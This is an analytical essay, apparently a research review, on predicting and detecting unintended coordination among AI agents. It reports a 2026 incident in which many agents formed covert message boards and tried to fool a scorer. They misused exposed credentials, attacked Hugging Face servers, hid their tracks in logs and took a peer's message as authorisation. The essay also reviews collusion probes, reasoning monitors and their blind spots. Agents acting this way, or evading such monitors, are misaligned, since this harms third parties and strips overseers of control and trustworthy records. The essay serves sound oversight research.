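| How agents pick up a tactic | Over millions of games, as training changes the network | Within hours, by reading and reasoning, helped by habits from training |
| Network | Often one for the whole team | Mostly copies of one model |
| Common interest | One reward for the team | Separate scores, but the same obstacle |
| Communication | Mostly through actions | Written messages, plans and programs |
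| Environment | A few objects and actions chosen by the designers | Working computers, a shared store and, later, the internet |

Designers of a self-play system can compare saved versions of the network and watch a tactic spread over millions of games. The July message board spread to dozens of agents within hours, without any change to the model, but earlier training had prepared the model for it. In OpenAI's account, this began on 8 May, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from links it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the software store, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store on purpose, and training went on to reinforce such exchanges. Part of the behaviour therefore developed gradually, as in self-play, and someone could have measured it as it grew.

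Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which makes their behavior easier to forecast. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents running on the same model gave a code branch exactly the same name. If a model picks an option 60% of the time, a researcher who asks it ten times will almost certainly see that option. Rare choices are much harder to find this way, but they can still matter, since a single agent is enough to start a message board.

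Copies of a model don't automatically cooperate, though. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents disabled one another's accounts, killed one another's processes and disguised hostile code as a rival's work. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. OpenAI's agents had no such conflict in July. One agent's success took nothing from the others, and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all.

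Language lets agents share a plan instead of finding it by chance, but they may also follow one another's plans too readily. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had reasoned it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

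The environment matters most for predicting the form of a tactic. A hide-and-seek agent can only move, grab and lock, and its designers still misjudged what those actions allowed. An agent with a working computer can exploit previously unknown software flaws, as the July agents did, so nobody can list all its possible tactics in advance.

Self-play results therefore suggest that some agents will probably coordinate if they gain by acting together, can affect one another and make enough attempts. Results from games don't show how often, how quickly or by what means language-model agents will do so.

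### Language models trained in teams

The two kinds of agent are becoming more alike because developers now train language models to work in teams. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to start and direct up to 100 helper agents. The reward included a bonus for working in parallel, which Moonshot gradually reduced. Its successor, K2.6, can direct up to 300 helpers, although the survey doesn't treat this figure as evidence about training.

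OpenAI's models learned to use an official collaboration tool, and CyberScoop quotes the company as saying that the main model in the July attack "was trained to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". OpenAI also uses large groups of agents deliberately. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) notes that about 10,000 agents worked at the same time in the group that produced the company's final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

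Zarov and colleagues trained their own model much as the hiders were trained. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. All of them run the same network, write to one another on a message board and learn from a single team reward, with no estimate of what each contributed. They face no opposing team, but a time limit gives the agents a reason to work in parallel.

The reward did not specify how the agents should organise themselves. During training on software projects, the share of hires with a leading role rose from about 1% to 11%. The designers had already put a chief executive at the top, so only the extra layer of management emerged from training. Across tasks, the share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Initial plans that split the work by component fell from 71% to 36%, while plans with separate building, testing and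 reviewing stages rose from 22% to 49%.

In three tests of oversight, the agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, but in two of the tests they became less likely to report such actions to humans as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded reporting, though they have not tested that explanation. In the third test, reporting fell midway through training and then recovered, so a forecast made at the midpoint would have been wrong.

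Teams can also learn without a leader. In Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, three agents with separate networks bid for each turn, and the highest bidder acts. A bid b between zero and one also sets how much credit the agent passes back to whoever acted before it:

vₜ = rₜ + bₜ₊₁vₜ₊₁, and the agent keeps (1 − bₜ)vₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at turn t and vₜ is the value credited to that turn. Suppose an agent that gathers wood wins the first turn with a bid of 0.4 and earns nothing. A second agent then wins with a bid of 0.8, makes a tool and earns 10. The toolmaker keeps 0.2 × 10 = 2 and passes back 8, of which the wood gatherer keeps 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. The wood gatherer therefore receives credit for its useful work, although the reward came later.

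Xu and colleagues used this method in the video game Minecraft, where the agents had to make an iron pickaxe. At the 120th decision of a game, the wood gatherer took about 80% of the turns before this training and about 45% afterwards, while the miner's share rose from about 10% to 40%. Nobody set this schedule, and this change means that a test of how a team divides its work can go out of date as training continues.

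### Was July 2026 just poor isolation?

Some critics think the July incident reveals more about OpenAI's carelessness than about coordination. They say the company gave a shared store to persistent agents with a habit of cheating, didn't watch them closely enough and missed the warnings. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argues that a science-fiction version of the story distracts from the culpability of people at OpenAI. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, blames the decision to connect language models to powerful tools and let them run for long periods without supervision. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals.

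The agents could not have built this board without a store they could all write to, as the critics say. But poor isolation and reward hacking don't explain why 1,200 agents worked together instead of cheating separately. Their training in collaboration may have encouraged them to cooperate. The circumstances don't seem especially rare either. Agents also improvised channels on a public wiki and at other companies, developers routinely train models to be persistent, and large sets of tasks often contain some that don't work.

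Newport's reactions show how easily an event can seem predictable afterwards. In his essay, he called the messages between unrelated agents "the most unexpected and cool part" of the incident. In an update on 1 September, after readers pointed out that the model had reportedly been tuned to cooperate, he wrote that this might have made the communication "somewhat expected". Knowing about the tuning would have improved a forecast made in June, but he accepted the explanation after he knew the result, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

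The dispute over what to call the agents began when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" had arisen at OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports that many critics accused him of treating software as people and taking responsibility away from the company. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, accepts the criticism about responsibility but thinks an imprecise metaphor can help non-experts understand the danger. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that AI companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* denies that the problem is mostly prosaic.

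The word "civilization" is useful to a forecaster if it leads to better predictions. It suggests a culture that outlives its members, and there is some evidence for this within July, when later agents adopted rules that earlier ones had written down. Between the June and July boards, however, OpenAI had erased the messages, so anything that survived probably did so through the model's training. The word also suggests a common purpose, but most of the agents that joined the attack thought it would help with their own tasks, and OpenAI describes agents that ignored requests to pause, blocked one another's work or refused to take part. "Group" describes all this adequately without suggesting a lasting culture or a common purpose.

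The agents' own words may still be useful evidence. Newport warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and may borrow from stories about rebellious machines. Rao, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, suggests that such language can affect what agents do even when it is a false explanation of their behaviour. The imaginary check on the agents' transcripts fits this suggestion, because messages about it shaped most of the group's work.

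### How well have people predicted it?

A forecast can address whether coordination will appear, when it will appear or what form it will take. These are three examples:

| Who | Whether | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers of hide-and-seek | Expected most of the tactics | Thought the game was finished when two stages were still to come | Right about forts, wrong about the last stage and the food-protection game |
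| Epoch AI in 2025, on training models to coordinate | Right | Right, with a wide window | Broadly right |
| Ajeya Cotra in 2026, before investigating the July attack | Doubted that separate agents had worked together | Did not apply, as the attack was over | Wrong about scale, channels and goals |

The designers of hide-and-seek twice misjudged what form the agents' strategies would take, first with box surfing and again with the trap in the food-protection game. Their game also shows why timing is hard to predict. The agents reached their first three new stages after 25, 100 and 110 million games, or one every 37 million games on average. If stages had kept arriving at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the next 270 million games would have been less than one in a thousand. A forecaster who wrongly assumed that new strategies arrive at a constant rate would therefore have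 been almost certain, shortly before the agents discovered box surfing, that they would develop no more.

Replies to a known tactic came much faster than new attacks. After the seekers learned to use ramps, the total number of games grew by only 10% before the hiders learned ramp defence. After the seekers learned box surfing, it grew by about 20% before the hiders learned to lock the boxes. For the seekers to find a new way in, the total had to grow about fourfold the first time and three-and-a-half-fold the second. If this pattern holds elsewhere, it should be easier to predict when a counter-move will appear than when a new attack will. However, the pattern is based on only four intervals in one game.

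In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI argued in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* that companies would stop assigning fixed roles to agents and train models to coordinate instead. The group wrote that it "wouldn't be surprised" to see major announcements within a year or two. Moonshot's came within nine months, and OpenAI's account of its collaboration tool within about a year. The forecast was correct but cautious, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already advertising for experts in multi-agent systems. It also concerned what companies would choose to do, which is easier to predict than what their agents will do without permission.

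Cotra's case is more discouraging. She was one of METR's investigators, and afterwards published a list of five things she had been very wrong about when she started:

- She had assumed that a few agents broke out separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. There were about 1,200 separate agents.
- She had suspected that reports of agents "leaving notes" were garbled, or that agents had occasionally come across one another's files. They had built several active message boards.
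- She had thought they attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. They mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer.
- She had not expected agents to risk their own tasks for the sake of the group.
- She had not seen agents make sophisticated attempts to cover up misbehaviour before. These agents put great effort into tampering with the records of their actions.

Cotra made these mistakes after the attack, when OpenAI had already announced that its agents were responsible. Predicting the same details in June would have been even harder. She wrote the list from memory and gave no probabilities, so it shows which expectations failed but not how confident she had been.

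She has also made a prediction that others can check. In late August 2026, she wrote that within six months (by the end of February 2027), the most advanced agents would probably be capable of setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company. The prediction is about capability, so it would not be refuted if no such operation has happened by then.

These examples probably make forecasters look worse than they are, because researchers are more likely to publish surprising behavior than behavior everyone expected.

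### Why a clean test proves little

Suppose an agent starts an unauthorised message board once in every 10,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs would miss this behaviour with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 0.90. In 50,000 runs, it would occur at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 0.99.

If each such agent acted alone, the developer could expect about five odd runs in 50,000, which might do little harm. But one start is enough to involve hundreds of agents if others can find the board and join it. The developer can therefore infer little from the probability of a start about how many agents will eventually take part.

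A test with no incidents also leaves the true rate quite uncertain. If the true rate were one incident in 330 runs, a test of 1,000 runs would still show none about 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance of any incident in 50,000 runs is below 5%, a developer would need about 2.9 million test runs without an incident.

Choosing the right tasks makes testing more efficient. Most of the tasks discussed on the July board came from the 22% that no model had solved. If agents start boards only on such tasks, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a rate of about 1 in 2,200 on the unsolved ones. A thousand runs on those tasks alone would reveal the behaviour with probability 0.37, instead of 0.10 for runs across all tasks, and 10,000 runs would reveal it with probability 0.99. But the developer has to know in advance to test the unsolved tasks.

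The July incident allows a rough estimate of the real rate. METR found that agents had started at least two boards independently. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, that is one start per 10,000 agents, the same as in the example. But with only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800. This range assumes that each agent was equally likely to start a board, but an agent that found an existing board had less reason to create another, and the model had already trained while agents were using an earlier one.

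The group's growth was no easier to extrapolate. The main board had 53 agents after three hours and 76 after six, so growth was slowing. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. Predicting the group's final size would have required OpenAI's launch schedule as well as the early growth figures.

### Methods that try to predict

One way to forecast coordination is to vary the number of agents and look for a pattern. Zarov and colleagues found that a team with eight specialists outperformed a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. With two other models, the same arrangement lowered scores on 12 of the 16. Xu and colleagues found that their teams did better in Minecraft when they had more agents than in training. Whether extra agents help therefore depends partly on how developers trained the model, and a trend measured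 on one model may be reversed in another.

These studies also measure success at assigned tasks, which is only indirectly related to unauthorised coordination, but they can help predict when developers will want to use teams. Zarov and colleagues found that a single agent given as much computing as a team recovered about four fifths of the team's advantage, though they estimated that it took about three times as long. Teams are therefore most attractive when time is short.

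Staged tests come closer to the conditions of July. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Each agent had its own machine, and the group shared a forum and code storage. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' changes made it into the finished program. A group of 80 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and a group of 80 Claude Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but the groups completed few of them.

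Later models behaved differently, so tests on one generation would have been a poor guide to how the next would divide its work. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with substantial work on shared files. Telling the agents which roles to take, or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference.

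Scarce resources produced another kind of failure. In one run, agents competing for a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117. No agent had to be aiming for this result, because similar agents had reacted to the same shortage in the same way. A test with a single agent would have shown only frequent requests.

Anthropic does not report how accurately such tests predict what agents do outside them. The 80 agents in its fantasy game struggled to coordinate despite instructions to work together, whereas OpenAI's July group organised itself without permission. Someone who relied on the game's results would probably have underestimated OpenAI's agents. The models and tasks differed, and nobody has tried to predict one result from the other, so the comparison can't show how predictive staged tests could become.

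Researchers can also estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs without waiting for it, for example by breaking it into steps. Suppose 1 agent in 10 starts exploring a shared store, 1 in 50 of those leaves a file, and 1 in 20 of those files contains a request for help from other agents. The complete sequence happens once in 10,000 runs, but a researcher can measure each step separately by starting new runs from the point just before it. A few hundred runs per step would give a rough estimate.

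Another way to forecast coordination is to extrapolate from the situations that come closest to producing it. For each test situation, a researcher can estimate the probability that the model will take the first step. Suppose the highest such probability is 1 in 100,000 among ten situations, 1 in 10,000 among a hundred, and 1 in 1,000 among a thousand. If the pattern continues, the highest will be about 1 in 100 among ten thousand situations. This forecast fails if the pattern breaks down or if deployed agents meet situations unlike those tested.

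Both calculations require researchers to know which behaviour to look for. Someone measuring how often agents leave files would have missed the July board, where agents put their messages in folder names. Each estimate also applies to only one version of a model. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which could make them much less likely to join such a group. The company built its test of how often models break into outside systems only after the incident, so nobody can check whether it would have predicted the attack.

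The agents' earlier behaviour may have been the best available basis for a forecast. They had been using the store to communicate since May. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file used a login token that a Hugging Face user had accidentally exposed. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence linking the events of 26 May to the July attack, but both involved the same site and the same kind of credentials.

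On 7 July, someone with all these records could reasonably have predicted that agents would soon build another board in the new store, and that some might use other people's credentials on Hugging Face. It would have been much harder to predict that 700 agents would attack the company's servers. Even the first two predictions look easier now than they would have then, because the events of May stand out only because we know what followed. OpenAI's later review covered millions of runs, which must have contained many other oddities that had no further consequences. A fair test would give those records to someone who doesn't know about the attack and ask which ones deserve attention.

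## How can unintended coordination be detected?

Training and testing already produce scores, ratings and event counts. These records can show that agents changed their behaviour, but rarely that they acted together. Investigators can get stronger evidence by changing something in the agents' situation and watching how they respond. They can also examine agents' messages, written reasoning and internal activity, though each has given misleading results.

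### What scores and counts miss

In the toy soccer game, shooting and passing score equally often against defenders that mix pressing and covering in the right proportions. Attackers could then switch from always shooting to always passing without changing the reward curve. A change in the curve doesn't necessarily mean the attackers have changed strategy either, since their scoring rate may fall only because the defenders have changed.

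Skill ratings have a similar weakness. The Elo system, used in chess, gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference. A player rated 70 points above another should score about 60%. But if A beats B in 60% of games, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 60%, all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts an even match every time and misses the differences in how they play. A higher rating also doesn't show why a team improved, since a team can improve by running faster as well as by passing.

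Behavioral statistics help detect a new strategy only if researchers choose to measure something that the strategy changes noticeably. In hide-and-seek, box surfing barely changed how far boxes moved, and the simulated soccer players learned to make long passes while their total number of passes hardly changed.

Similar behaviour does not prove coordination either. If a server fails and 50 agents switch to the backup within a minute, they may all be reacting to the same failure without knowing about one another. Copies of one model are especially likely to react alike independently. To detect coordination, it is useful to compare what each agent did with what it would have done if it had ignored the others, which usually requires an experiment.

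### Removing, swapping and blocking

In an intervention test, a researcher changes one thing about an agent's partner or messages, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the agent behaves differently. A simulator makes this easy because the researcher can restart the same situation hundreds of times and average out random variation.

Removing the partner is the simplest test, but its result is hard to interpret. Suppose a two-player soccer team wins 70% of its matches, and one player alone wins 40%. Much of that drop may come from being a player short. If a basic substitute that has never trained with the team brings the win rate back to 65%, only 5 of the 30 lost percentage points depend on that particular partner.

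The cross-play test swaps partners between training runs. It can expose private conventions, like those of the racing drones that avoided collisions only within their original group. But a good cross-play result doesn't rule out coordination. For example, the cooking programs written by coding agents worked almost as well with unfamiliar partners as with their own.

A researcher could also replace the partner with a recording of its moves from another game. The recording is as active as the real partner but can't respond to anything. If the remaining player does just as well with the recording, the two were probably not adjusting to each other.

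Blocking a channel shows whether agents depend on it, but an agent that has always received messages may act strangely when it gets none, even if their content never affected its behavior. Replacing each message with another that the sender might plausibly have sent avoids this problem.

Outside a simulator, a block may not last, because agents can start a new channel, as OpenAI's agents did in its rebuilt software store.

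### Does the partner react more than an outsider?

Researchers call it positive listening when one agent's message measurably changes another agent's actions. Positive signalling means only that an agent's messages reflect what it sees or does, whether or not they affect other agents.

To define positive listening formally, let π(a | h, z) be the probability that the listener takes action a after history h and message z. Let π̄(a | h) be the average of that probability over the messages the speaker could have sent at that point. Positive listening is then the average, over all turns, of

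½ Σₐ |π(a | h, z) − π̄(a | h)|

Positive listening is zero for a listener that ignores messages. Suppose a seller receives two messages equally often. It keeps its price with probability 0.9 after one and 0.2 after the other, and otherwise lowers it. Its average probability of keeping the price is 0.55, which differs from both 0.9 and 0.2 by 0.35, so positive listening is 0.35.

Ordinary teamwork also produces positive listening, in which one agent's messages change another's behavior, so positive listening alone doesn't show that agents share a secret code. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, October 2026) therefore compares the partner's reactions with an outsider's. Any agent can react to what a message means, but only one that knows the code should react to its exact wording.

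The method uses records of past runs. A language model rewords a message while keeping its meaning, and the researcher replays the same moment to the partner with each wording. The researcher then does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the partner's model that has the same public history but not the partner's private instructions, memory or notes. The score is how much the partner's actions change minus how much the outsider's do. Because models give varying answers to identical prompts, the method first subtracts the difference between two sets of replies to the unchanged message.

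Denamganaï tested this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on the same model. In some markets, two sellers shared a code in which a message beginning with S meant "hold your price" and one beginning with L meant "lower it". A second model looked for collusion by reading all the sellers' messages. Each condition had ten markets:

| Condition | Partner's reaction minus outsider's | Markets flagged by the message reader |
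|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| Two sellers share a reward | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, and one seller states its plans openly | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and secret code | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
| Code, with a stated plan that agrees with it | 0.48 | 9 of 10 |
| Code, with a stated plan that contradicts it | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

The last two rows come from different hours of the same ten markets. The score was clearly above zero whenever there was a code and close to zero otherwise. In an earlier comparison, the partner's reaction to rewording was 0.615 and the outsider's was 0.000, so the gap came entirely from the partner.

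The message reader did badly. It flagged more markets without collusion than markets with the secret code, and when it saw only the speaker's messages, it flagged none of the 50 markets. Some of the nine flags in the first row, which Denamganaï treats as mistakes, may have been correct, because the sellers in those markets talked openly about price floors although nobody had told them to. A search for unintended coordination should find uninstructed talk of this kind.

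The experiment shows that the test can detect a code that a partner follows. It doesn't show that agents would invent one, since the researcher supplied the code and a script wrote the speaker's messages. The test would also have been little use on OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because they mostly wrote to one another in words any copy of the model could understand. The partner and the outsider would probably have reacted alike, however closely the agents were working together.

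### Information that only the group carries

Another approach is to look for patterns in the whole group's behaviour using mutual information. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is measured in bits, and learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit.

Take two random bits and let the outcome be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match:

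| First bit | Second bit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Seeing only one of the two bits does not help someone predict whether the outcome is 0 or 1. Each bit alone therefore provides 0 bits of information about the outcome, but both together provide 1. Information that sources provide only in combination is called synergy. If both bits are instead copies of the outcome, either one provides the full bit and the other adds nothing, so the information is redundant.

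Information decomposition splits what two sources reveal about an outcome into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

The information X₁ alone provides about Y is the sum of the redundant part and X₁'s unique part, and the same holds for X₂. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to add a rule, commonly that the redundant part equals the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). The redundant part is then 0 bits for the exclusive-or, which leaves 1 bit of synergy, and 1 bit for the copies, which leaves no synergy.

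A high synergy figure doesn't by itself prove coordination. If two agents in the left-right game choose sides by independent coin tosses, their choices carry one bit of information about whether they match, and all of it is synergy, even though the agents aren't coordinating. A trained pair that always goes left coordinates perfectly, but all four parts are zero because the outcome never varies and there is no uncertainty to reduce. The measure is informative only when it is applied to a suitable outcome and compared with a baseline.

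### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies these ideas to a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, see one another's guesses or know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

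Ten agents whose guesses must add up to 53 can't succeed if they all behave the same way. If they all guess 5, the total is 50, and if they all move up to 6, it jumps to 60. Human groups reach the target by settling into different roles, with some people adjusting their guesses and others keeping theirs fixed.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona, including a name, an occupation and personality traits. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

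The main measures test whether agents' current guesses predict what happens next better together than separately. As a control, Riedl compared each group with scrambled versions of its own data. One scramble mixed up which agent had made which guess, which removed any lasting roles. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which kept the agent's own habits but broke the connection with what the others were doing. Further checks accounted for gradual trends and for information measures' upward bias in small samples.

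Synergy was above the baseline in all three conditions, including the one with only the rules. Personas gave agents more stable differences, such as a tendency to guess low. The guesses of small subgroups reliably predicted how far the whole group would miss next time only when agents had both personas and the instruction to think about others. Pairs of agents provided most of that information, and including a third agent added little.

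The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. This fits the idea that a team needs both a common aim and different roles. Three of four other models gave similar results, but the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept overshooting and undershooting the target.

Riedl's method is weakest at detecting coordination in individual groups. On one of the two main synergy tests, only about 3.5% of groups had significant results at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The strong evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so an investigator with one suspicious group could not rely on this test to tell whether its members were coordinating.

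Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They object that authors now use "emergence" and "synergy" to mean several different things, so nobody can compare the resulting claims or prove them wrong. A numerical criterion would make such claims easier to compare and test.

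Synergy alone would be too narrow a test for unintended coordination. The agents of De Marzo and colleagues, which all settled on the same meaningless option, would show redundancy rather than synergy, yet a developer might well want to know that a thousand agents had made the same choice. Synergy is also hard to measure, because researchers disagree about how to define redundancy, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that a full decomposition is unworkable for six or more sources. Studying small subsets is possible, but a group of 1,200 agents contains about 719,000 pairs and 287 million sets of three.

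Synergy also doesn't establish intent or harm. The exclusive-or of two random bits is synergistic without any intent, and Riedl notes that synergy arises in simple learning systems and in models of contagion. Agents that divide up the repair of a server could produce the same synergy measurements as agents that divide up an attack on it. To tell these apart, an investigator has to look at what the agents did and what they were supposed to do.

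### Reading internal activity

As a language model processes each word, it produces a long list of internal numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as one that appears when the model is lying. A probe could in principle reveal collusion that agents never put into words.

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simulated committees in which some members had secret instructions to collude. They combined the scores of all the agents in a group and measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen colluding group higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

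The best probing method for each of four models scored 0.99 or higher on a task the probes had not been trained on, in which blackjack players passed hidden signals through table talk. Claude Sonnet, given some examples and the same kind of conversations to read, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs. But the probes worked only partly in games where collusion had developed without instructions. Reading the text would have helped little in one of those games, because agents expressed their coordination in words in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

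These high scores may not mean what they seem to. In the committees, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the instruction and refused to follow it:

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained by the published method: colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
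| Improved probe: colluders against refusers | 1.00 |
| Improved probe, with the instruction removed from the text | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |

The published method could not distinguish colluders from refusers. The improved probe was trained on examples that included refusers and seemed perfect, but it relied mostly on the instructions, which included a note telling the refusers that they had declined. Without the instructions, it did only slightly better than chance. Part of that drop may have occurred because the probe was not trained on conversations with the instructions removed.

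The last row is more encouraging. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each decide whether to collude, so a probe trained on those decisions could not rely on differences in the instructions. Its score of 0.73 suggests that a model's activity contains some trace of the decision. In another experiment, they trained the collusive goal into the model instead of stating it in a prompt. Probes separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but the probes may have detected either the goal or some other trace of that training.

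The same study shows that a test can easily overstate how well a detector works. A rule that only looks for votes for the colluders' option scores 0.990 after the committee has voted, but before the vote it has no votes to check.

Probes also need labelled examples, which exist only for behaviour that someone has anticipated. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, tried to detect collusion without labelled examples. Their method translates each agent's internal activity into a list of words the agent is inclined to say, even if it doesn't say them. It then looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group.

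Across four models, this detection method reached an average AUROC of 0.921 on the committee task. Its AUROC rose from 0.78 after one round of discussion to 0.92 after three. When it flagged a group of four agents, it almost always separated the colluding pair from the honest pair, but it did not identify which pair was colluding.

When the agents had different jobs, such as one developer and three reviewers, the average fell to 0.519, close to chance. Agents with similar jobs share job-related concepts whether or not they collude, and in most useful teams the agents have different jobs. The colluders in this study also had instructions that the honest agents lacked, so the concepts they shared may have come partly from those instructions. Like all these methods, this one requires access to the model's internals, which only the maker of a closed model has.

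### Reading written reasoning

A monitor can instead read what an agent writes to itself as it works. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues describe this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) as a promising way to catch an intention to misbehave. They warn that it will miss some cases and may stop working as developers change how they build models.

The July incident shows that reading agents' reasoning can reveal behavior that their final answers alone would not. OpenAI searched the reasoning from past training and discovered that agents had been using improvised channels. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents were also "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic scorer.

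OpenAI ran these searches with hindsight, and says it used what it had learned from the incident to improve them. A better test of such monitoring would use incidents its developers had not studied.

Agents' actions can also differ from their stated plans. In Colosseum, agents often planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions. Reading only what agents tell one another is an even weaker way to detect collusion. In 57% of the collusion attempts that Mohsin and Rahman staged, no colluder argued publicly for the group's secret aim before the vote. Even with a complete record of every agent's public position, a reader allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of honest groups caught just 5% of attempts.

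Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose agents coordinate in 1% of 10,000 runs, and a monitor catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. It flags 90 of the 100 runs with coordination and 495 of the 9,900 without it, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct.

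The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = bc / [bc + (1 − b)f]

where b is the share of runs with coordination, c is the share of these that the monitor catches, and f is the share of other runs that it wrongly flags. When b is small, f matters most:

| Share of other runs wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
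| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | About 10 | 90% |

A high AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all possible alarm thresholds, including unusable ones. A version of the probe trained on agents' own choices had an AUROC of 0.91 for whole committees, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest groups, it caught only 45% of attempts. In the example above, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

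False alarms take up staff time. OpenAI now expects staff who receive an urgent alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At half an hour each, 585 alarms would take about 290 hours of work. Staff who mostly see false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones. Even a correct alarm may not prompt staff to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alarm on 27 June did not lead on-call staff to stop the test.

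A second monitor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it is just as accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's, then checking the 585 flagged runs would confirm 81 of the 90 correct alarms and only about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be right. If both monitors run on the same model and flag the same harmless behaviour, the second check may remove very few false alarms. It makes more sense to combine different kinds of evidence, such as an agent's reasoning and server records.

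### Watching groups and shared resources

A monitor that examines agents one at a time can miss coordination even if it judges each agent correctly. For example, one agent might leave a file in a shared folder, another might read it, and a third might start work on something new. Each action may be harmless on its own, so the monitor needs a record that connects them to detect that a group is forming.

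Behavior that is unremarkable in one agent can be suspicious when many agents do it more often than expected. Suppose an honest agent leaves an unexpected file in a shared store in 1% of runs. Then 1,000 honest agents running once each would leave about ten files, and 60 would be too many to attribute to chance. The agents may have coordinated, but a broken tool could also have caused many of them to leave files independently. An investigator could test for positive listening by checking whether other agents read the files and then behaved differently from agents that didn't read them.

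Averaging over a whole group can hide a small subgroup, so Mohsin and Rahman adapted a method that epidemiologists use to find local outbreaks of disease. For every possible set C of suspects, the monitor calculates

(average score in C − average score outside C) ÷ √(1/number in C + 1/number outside C)

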